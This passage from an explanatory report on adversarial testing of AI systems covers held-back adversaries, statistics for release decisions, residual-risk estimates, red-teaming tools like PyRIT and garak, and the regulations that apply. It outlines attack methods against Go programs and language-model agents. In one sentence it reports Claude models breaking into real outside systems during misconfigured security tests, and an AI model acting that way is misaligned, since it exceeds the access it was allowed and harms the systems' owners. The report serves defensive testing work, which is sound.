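| Train an adversary against a very strong system | 293 V100 days for the May 2024 KataGo network | Before a major release |
| Test with the held-back adversary | Similar to training any other adversary | Only before a release |

If the work divides evenly, 293 processor-days of computation would take about three days on 100 processors. That is feasible before a major release but not after every small change.

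If a search finds no flaws in a new version, the tester can check that the search works by running it with the same budget on an old version that has a known flaw. If it misses that flaw, finding nothing in the new version is only weak evidence that the new version is free of flaws.

After a repair, the developer should also rerun the tests that the model used to pass. It helps to leave some examples of each failure out of the repair training and test the model on them afterwards, because a model that passes only the examples it trained on has probably memorised them.

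### The held-back adversary

Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on data left out of its training, since a good score on the training data may reflect memorisation. The same reasoning applies to adversaries. The final KataGo network in the nine-round experiment reliably beat the eight adversaries used to train it, but lost to others that it had not trained against.

A held-back adversary can become useless, even if the model never trains on it, when the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a developer plays 200 games between the adversary and each of 20 candidate versions, all of which have a true failure rate of 3%. There is about a 70% chance that at least one candidate will lose two games or fewer. If that happens and the developer releases the best candidate, they would report a failure rate of 1% or less instead of 3%. The developer should therefore run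 the held-back adversary only against the version they have already chosen.

If a version fails against an adversary, the developer will want to know why, and any repair will use what the adversary revealed. After that, the adversary belongs with the ordinary tests, and the developer needs a new adversary for the next release.

The held-back adversary should also differ from the others in more than its random seed. The "gift" adversary, for example, started from a version that had not yet learned the ring attack and found a flaw unrelated to rings. An adversary trained against last year's model may be out of date, so a stricter test is to continue training it against the frozen candidate before the final games.

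Microsoft's *Benchmark Scenarios* describes a test for language models that runs different attacker models against the same target and compares how often they succeed. A developer could easily use most of these attackers during development and reserve one for testing the release, although the reserved model would add little if it used the same tricks as the others.

### Deciding whether a new version is worse

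Suppose the last release lost 2 of 200 games (1%) to a fixed adversary, and the new version loses 9 of 200 (4.5%). The developer has to decide whether the new version is worse or the difference is due to chance.

If the two versions were equally vulnerable, each of the 11 losses would have been about equally likely to fall on either. The probability that at least nine would fall on the new version is

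*P* = Σ C(200, *k*) · C(200, 11 − *k*) / C(400, 11) ≈ 0.031, summed over *k* = 9, 10 and 11,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Statisticians call this Fisher's exact test. A split at least this uneven in either direction has a probability of about 0.062. By the common 5% standard, the developer would block the release after asking whether the new version is worse, but not after asking whether the two versions differ. A release gate is there to catch versions that are worse, so the 3.1% is the relevant figure. Nine is also the smallest number of losses that this test would flag, since eight would give 5.2%.

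Two hundred games are too few to tell how much worse the new version is. Its true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, and the last release's from 0.1% to 3.6%. The sensible decision is to hold the release, look at the nine lost games and play more. For example, the developer could play 1,000 new games with each version and base the decision only on those. If the true rates are 1% and 4.5%, the versions should lose about 10 and 45 games, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. If the versions are equally vulnerable, each should lose about 27. The developer has to fix this rule in advance, because a developer who keeps adding games until the result looks acceptable will eventually approve some bad versions.

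Many build systems use a fixed threshold instead. *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, a guide from the makers of the language-model testing tool Promptfoo, shows how to stop a build if fewer than 95% of its tests pass. In this example, the last release would pass 99% of the games and the new version 95.5%, so both would get through even though losses had more than quadrupled. A threshold this close to the true pass rate also makes the results erratic. If the new version really loses 4.5% of games, it would fail more than a quarter of such 200-game tests.

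Small tests miss most moderate declines. If the true loss rate rose from 1% to 2%, a comparison of 200 games with each version would detect the change only about 9% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 1,800 games with each version. A release rule that blocks a version only if it is provably worse therefore favours developers who test little.

The developer can instead require evidence that the new version is not much worse, for example that its loss rate is at most one percentage point higher than the old version's. If each version lost 2 of 200 games, the true increase could still be as high as about 1.6 points, so the new version would fail the test. If both versions truly lose 1% of games, each would need to play about 1,200 games for the new one to have an 80% chance of passing.

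The comparison is more informative if the developer starts both versions from the same positions with the same random seeds, much as the differential stress test of ACAS X did, and counts only the pairs with different results. If the new version lost the same two games as the old one plus seven others, all seven differing pairs would go against the new version. The probability of that happening by chance alone is 1 in 128.

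These calculations assume that the games are independent. If both sides play without randomness from one starting position, nine losses are the same game repeated nine times. The calculations also treat the adversary as fixed. If the developer trains a new adversary against each version, the difference between 2 and 9 losses may reflect how well each training run went, and playing more games won't correct for that. The developer needs several adversaries per version, all trained with the same budget.

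Language-model tests often have many categories, such as privacy, harmful content and prompt injection. With 20 independent categories, each tested at the 5% level, a version that is no worse than the last would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Mistakes by the judge can be a bigger problem than chance. An example run from Microsoft's *Adaptive Scenarios* lists its judge's accuracy as 89%. A judge that is wrong about one time in ten could easily hide the difference between failure rates of 1% and 4.5%, so a person should check the flagged failures before anyone compares the rates.

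Some failures should block a release regardless of the statistics. If a stored failure could injure somebody and the new version reproduces it even once, the developer already knows that the failure is still possible.

### Estimating what random tests have not found

The developer also wants to know how many kinds of failure the tests have not yet found. Ecologists who catch insects in a rainforest similarly want to know how many species they have missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applies their statistical methods to software, treating each test as a captured insect and each kind of behaviour as a species.

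Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests drawn at random from a stated distribution and sorts the failures into types, 12 of which appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next test will show a new type is

*U* = *f*₁/*n* = 12/10,000 = 0.12%,

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of tests. Alan Turing developed this method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

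This estimate works because the next test is in almost the same position as each of the 10,000 tests already run. Exactly 12 of those tests produced a type of result that none of the other 9,999 had shown, and the next test differs only in having 10,000 others to compare with. If type *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the average value of *f*₁/*n* is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^(*n* − 1), while the average probability of seeing a new type is Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. For rare types these are nearly equal.

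At 0.12%, the developer should expect a new type after about 830 more tests. A count of 12 is small, so the true probability could be from about 0.06% to 0.21%. This probability covers all undiscovered types together and doesn't measure how many there are or how serious they might be.

A related formula gives *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) as the minimum number of undiscovered types, where *f*₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 6, at least about 12 types remain. Another 10,000 tests should then reveal seven or eight of them and reduce the chance of a new type on the next test to about 0.04%. Böhme cites a rule of thumb from ecology against forecasting beyond this point, where the number of tests has doubled. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using such estimates to work out how many small, deliberately planted faults the tests could ever detect.

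If none of the 10,000 tests fails, counting only types of failure would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. Böhme therefore counts all kinds of behaviour, such as the paths a program takes through its code. A first failure would also be a new kind of behaviour, so *f*₁/*n* estimates an upper limit on the probability that the next test fails.

For a trained agent, the estimate depends heavily on what someone decides to count as a kind of behaviour. If a clustering program splits one common fall into a dozen slightly different ones, the extra one-off types raise the estimate. If it puts all 12 one-off failures in a single group, the estimate drops to zero.

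The estimate can also be too high when one test reveals several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program whose 100th test enters a rarely used part of the code for the first time. This adds more than 1,000 pieces of code that only one test has reached, and *f*₁/*n* jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such piece, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. In the example with 10,000 tests, if the 12 one-off failure types had all come from seven games, this method would give 0.07%.

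### Why the estimate fails when an adversary chooses the tests

Good–Turing assumes that the chance of each kind of result stays the same from test to test. A search that learns from its results breaks this assumption. Böhme ran AFL, a fuzzer, on an image-processing library. After 10 minutes, the tests had reached 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%. Actual coverage was 83.3%, because AFL had found a productive kind of input and concentrated on it. Most of Böhme's other forecasts for this program were within about one percentage point.

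Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that adapt. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls that low. The paper proposes estimators that correct for this. However, a fuzzer's behaviour tends to settle as its discoveries slow, whereas an adversary trained by reinforcement learning can improve suddenly after a long time, as the cyclic adversary did against KataGo.

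A trained adversary can also make the estimate far too low by repeating itself. If it wins 10,000 games with the same trick, no failure type appears exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of finding a new type is zero. This shows only that the adversary has stopped exploring. An adversary rewarded for novelty would produce many one-off failures and a high estimate, but that estimate would reflect how the adversary searches rather than how the model behaves in use.

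A developer who wants a Good–Turing estimate should therefore run a separate set of random tests and leave out the adversary's results. The estimate then applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as those tests.

### Tools for automated build systems

For language models, open-source tools already automate the more routine steps. Promptfoo, which OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends, can run ordinary tests whenever someone proposes a change to a prompt and run attacks daily. The daily attacks matter because the model's supplier may update it without any change to the developer's files.

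Promptfoo's *Detecting Model Drift with Red Teaming* describes a typical schedule in which the same attacks run every day and the tool generates new ones weekly or monthly. Because new attacks vary in strength, they can hide a change in the model or make it look as if the model has changed when it hasn't. Only the daily replays therefore give a fair comparison between versions, but new attacks are needed to find unknown weaknesses.

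Promptfoo can also store successful attacks and retry them later. Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* explains that it retries them only against a target with the same label, so a developer who gives each release a new label would lose the history. In the guide's example, the tool mixes old attacks with new ones, removes duplicates and keeps the five most relevant, so it may drop an old failure. A developer who wants a particular failure to block every future release should make it a permanent test.

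NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* contains more than 190 probes, which send prompts designed to make a model fail in a particular way, for instance by leaking private data. Separate programs called detectors check the answers. By default, garak collects five answers to each prompt, since a model may refuse once and comply the next time. It reports a failure rate for each probe and logs every successful attack for the developer to replay.

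Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes a command that runs a packaged set of attacks on a chosen system and suits automated builds. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan*, the tester can label each run with the version under test to make later comparison easier. PyRIT can either try every selected technique on every harmful goal or choose techniques as it goes. In the second mode, it tries at most three techniques per goal by default and stops working on a goal as soon as one succeeds. After trying each technique at least once, it picks at random 20% of the time and otherwise picks the one that has worked most often. With ten techniques and 100 goals, this takes at most 300 attempts instead of 1,000. This mode is good for finding failures but worse for comparing releases, because the two versions may face different attacks.

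Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, is a more general framework for testing models. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a scorer. The institute's *Inspect* guide lists over 200 ready-made evaluations and an isolated environment where agents can run code safely. The tester can also limit the time, money or number of messages a run uses. The institute reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial.

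When a language model grades answers in Inspect, the default grader is the model under test. In a release comparison, the old and new versions would then each grade their own answers, so a difference in their scores might come from the grading. The tester should use the same separate grader for both.

For agents in simulators, the tool by Gross and colleagues does a similar job of running and logging tests.

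These tools mostly replay, rewrite and select known kinds of attack. Even when PyRIT learns which technique works best on a target, it chooses from a fixed list. Training an adversary changes the attacker itself, so it can find a strategy that nobody has listed, as one did against KataGo. That takes more computation and a reward that the adversary can't exploit.

A single round of prepared attacks can also miss what a persistent attacker would find. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacker model reads an agent's replies and changes its approach over several rounds. When they counted only the first attempt, the attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. A release gate that replays single messages could therefore show almost no failures, because it gives the attacker no chance to adapt to the agent's replies.

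A developer can combine the two approaches by training an attacker outside the build system, replaying its successful attacks on every build, and retraining it before each major release.

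## What keeps adversarial testing from being routine

Much of the software for adversarial testing is free, but a developer still needs computing time, a way to recognise failures, enough access to the model, and a reason to believe that the failures matter. Computing time is the easiest of these to measure.

### What the tests cost

The earlier cases differ in cost by several orders of magnitude:

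| Test | Researchers | What it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a simulated humanoid's fall | Uesato and colleagues | 33 runs, a little over an hour | One fall, which took random testing 77 hours |
| Adversary against a simulated humanoid | Gleave and colleagues | 8 hours on four processor cores | Won 86% of games |
| Stress test of ACAS X | Lee and colleagues | 2,000 scenarios per encounter on a laptop | Near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters |
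| Adversary against a self-driving truck | Warner and colleagues | 1,000 training episodes | Collisions at about two cents each |
| Fuzzing with MDPFuzz | Pang and colleagues | 12 hours on one machine | 81 to 162 crashes per system |
| Pass attack on KataGo | Wang and colleagues | 20.4 V100 days | Won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | Wang and colleagues | 2,223 V100 days | Won 97% of games at 4,096 visits |
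| Retrained attack on the May 2024 KataGo | Tseng and colleagues | 293 V100 days, starting from an older adversary | Won 75% of games at 4,096 visits |
| GPT-Red | Wallace and colleagues | About as much compute as reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model | Attacks that OpenAI used to train GPT-5.6 |

If a V100 GPU rents for one dollar an hour, the pass attack on Go cost roughly $490, the retraining for the May 2024 network $7,000, and the original cyclic attack $53,000. These sums are negligible for a company that builds self-driving cars but large for an open-source project or a university group.

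The table leaves out a lot of the work, such as finding good training settings and training adversaries that fail. Somebody also has to build a simulator. Without one, the tester has to run the real system, and Uesato and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from running it and paying people to supervise it.

An adversary also takes more compute to train when the system under test takes more compute to run. Tseng and colleagues found that when KataGo searched four times as much, their "atari" adversary needed slightly more than four times the compute to beat it, mostly because the practice games took longer. Language-model agents that reason at length or take hundreds of steps cause the same problem, so He and colleagues attacked their agents on only a selection of tasks.

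### Deciding what counts as a failure

Failures are much harder to recognise in a commercial product than in Go, where a program can count the points and declare a winner. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) shows this difficulty through interviews with 17 people in China whose work involves red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its flaws.

One tester worked from a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A program can check answers against such a list automatically, but it will miss harmful answers that use other words. Another tester, who worked on an AI system for schools, also looked for misleading material that the team called "not good" rather than harmful, which no list of banned terms would catch.

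Expert judgement may also miss failures. One team built a therapy chatbot with advice from psychologists. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or annoyed when the chatbot sent them. A judge model trained on the psychologists' standards would probably have rated those conversations acceptable.

*AVISE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a study that found most tools for testing language models treat each run in isolation, although the same prompt can produce different answers. The study calls for people and language models to judge results together. Human judges would catch some of the mistakes that judge models make, but they are slow, and the work can harm them. Testers told Ren and colleagues that labelling violent or pornographic output was exhausting, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological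 support.

Tseng and colleagues propose a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on the rules of a game. They call a system "human-robust" in a given environment if a person of ordinary skill could never get a substantially better outcome by taking over some of its decisions. An observer who knows everything about the situation chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't have to foresee the failure. The person must do better consistently, which rules out lucky guesses. The improvement must also be intentional. Some Go beginners waste moves capturing dead stones, which can accidentally stop an adversary from using them later, but this doesn't count.

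KataGo fails this test, because an amateur who took over in time could nearly always save the ring. The definition would also work for a self-driving car, if the tester let an ordinary driver take over in a simulator. But a person has to take over for each verdict, so the definition can't guide a search that makes thousands of runs a night. It also misses any mistake that people would make, and for tasks that people do badly, almost any system would pass.

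### Access and containment

An outside tester usually can't use the methods that worked best in earlier cases. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against KataGo and let it query KataGo's network. It won only about one game in twenty against two other programs that it could neither query nor train against. The lack of training probably explains much of the lower win rate, but an outsider with few chances to play a system would also be unable to train against it much.

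Uesato and colleagues built a failure predictor that needs records of the agent's own training. An outsider who receives only the finished agent doesn't have these records. The outsider could train some weaker agents, but these might fail in different situations. Angell and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, estimated rare failures of language models with methods that require the models' weights.

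Test results from one version of a system may also not apply to another. Wang and colleagues found that an adversary from early in training beat an early KataGo network but did not work well against later ones. The reverse was true of the final adversary. An outsider who tests a preview may therefore find flaws that the released version lacks and miss others that it has.

Testers often have little time, too. An outside tester with five days would need about 59 V100 GPUs running at once to match the 293 GPU-days used in the May 2024 attack, and would also need the company's permission to play that many games.

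These limits matter less when a similar open system exists, because an outsider can develop the attack on that system first, as Kellin Pelrine's wins on a public server showed.

If the system under test can use real computers, the tester also has to contain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

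### Who tests and why others do not

In 2020, few organisations tested their models against attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 with usable answers, only three said they secured their machine-learning systems, and the other 22 said they lacked the right tools (elsewhere the paper gives this second figure as 25 of 28). Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem.

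Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were secure against adversarial attacks. Ten of the 28 organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, so companies in other fields were probably even less prepared. The researchers proposed building adversarial tests into the automated release process. Tools like Promptfoo and PyRIT now make this much easier for language models.

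Automated testing is still not universal, even though the tools have improved. Ren and colleagues interviewed 15 red teamers. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. A few used AI for part of the work. One team, for example, used ChatGPT to rewrite false news stories into many variants for its tests.

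Many of the obstacles were organisational. Red teaming usually began after the software was built, and sometimes just before its public release, so a serious finding meant expensive changes and delay. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the testers should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In another project, testers paused the sensors behind an AI weather forecasting system, and their leaders ordered them to stop the attacks.

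The testers also had little influence. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would target the least compliant.

One participant said that testers who know how a model was trained are less creative because they tend to look for flaws related to its training. An adversary that starts from random weights isn't biased in this way, which is a reason to use one even when skilled human testers are available.

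These interviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The researchers found some participants through others, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The largest AI companies may work very differently. OpenAI, for example, trains attackers on a large scale.

The people who build models may also worry less about attacks than security specialists do. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Concern about attacks was associated with education (*p* = 0.017) and work experience (*p* = 0.035) in security, but not significantly with education (*p* = 0.101) or work experience (*p* = 0.056) in machine learning. This is very weak evidence, because ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only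 two people for comparison, and the difference between *p*-values of 0.035 and 0.056 means little.

A company that wants to start adversarial testing also has no agreed practice to follow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to assess the results. It mentions a concern that some red teaming is done more for show than to reduce risk.

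### Whether contrived failures matter

Some researchers think that most companies should spend their effort on more common problems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that trying to make models robust straight away is likely to be counterproductive for most companies. It recommends treating robustness separately from ordinary security and pursuing it only where the risk warrants it. It cites the interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues as evidence that companies are unprepared, so the two papers are not independent on that point.

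A survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that attacks on machine-learning systems do happen but are less common than other security incidents. It also notes that many of the attacks academics study take place in rather artificial settings. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) and asked researchers to use realistic threat models, which state what an attacker wants and can do.

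According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers made KataGo play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board, which made it look as if KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could control KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The cyclic attack doesn't have this problem because it uses only legal moves. A failure's frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to its importance when somebody benefits from causing it. David Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, which seems a reason to fix more common errors first. But if one opponent in a hundred used the attack against the unrepaired program and won 97% of the time, the attack would decide nearly 1% of all games, about ten times the rate at which such rings arise naturally.

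Low counts of past attacks may also be misleading. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine-learning systems, so some attacks may have gone unrecorded.

Adversaries also find flaws that matter when nobody is attacking. The network that Kuutti and colleagues tested would accelerate towards a car that was already braking, a situation that could arise on any highway. Wang and colleagues warn that failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences in financial trading or self-driving cars, but they argue by analogy, and their experiments don't show how likely such failures are.

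When there is no attacker, a tester can weight failures by their likelihood, as the ACAS X team did, and ignore the most far-fetched. Most developers should still deal with common errors first, but a night of fuzzing on one machine takes very little away from that work. The argument for putting off adversarial testing is much stronger when the test would take thousands of processor-days.

### What the law requires

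*Article 55* of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. They must also run adversarial tests to find and reduce those risks, and keep a record of the tests.

This duty has applied since August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can now demand access to a model for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. However, the Commission says it prefers to start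 with technical discussions with providers and may use these powers where discussions are not enough.

Article 55 does not specify a testing method. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice until a harmonised European standard is available, or by some other adequate means. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers to "a range of methods" for evaluating models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published final version of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists red-teaming, adversarial testing and simulations among them.

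The code is more specific about how hard testers should try. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories must match the abilities of potential misusers, for example by giving the model tools, fine-tuning it or letting it use more computation. A provider could do all this without training an adversary. But the code generally expects testing to be at least state of the art, so regulators might come to expect trained adversaries if more large developers follow OpenAI in using them.

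The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions described in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. A provider is exempt if it can show that its model is about as safe as one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exception could be risky because the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores may fail in different situations.

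Illinois passed the first US state law that requires outside audits of AI developers. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. From January 1, 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

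The Illinois law doesn't specify a testing method either. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and describe the audit's methodology in the report. The law gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit but doesn't explicitly mention running tests on the model.

An auditor could therefore approve a developer whose framework never mentions trained adversaries. If the framework promises such tests and the developer skips them, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The public may not learn much about the tests, because developers can redact the published report to protect trade secrets or security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state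 body has an explicit right to see the unredacted version.

OWASP describes a testing procedure in its October 2026 manual, but the manual is voluntary. Article 55 and the Illinois law impose duties only on developers of very large general-purpose models, so a company that makes warehouse robots with small, specialised networks could release them without any adversarial testing and violate neither.
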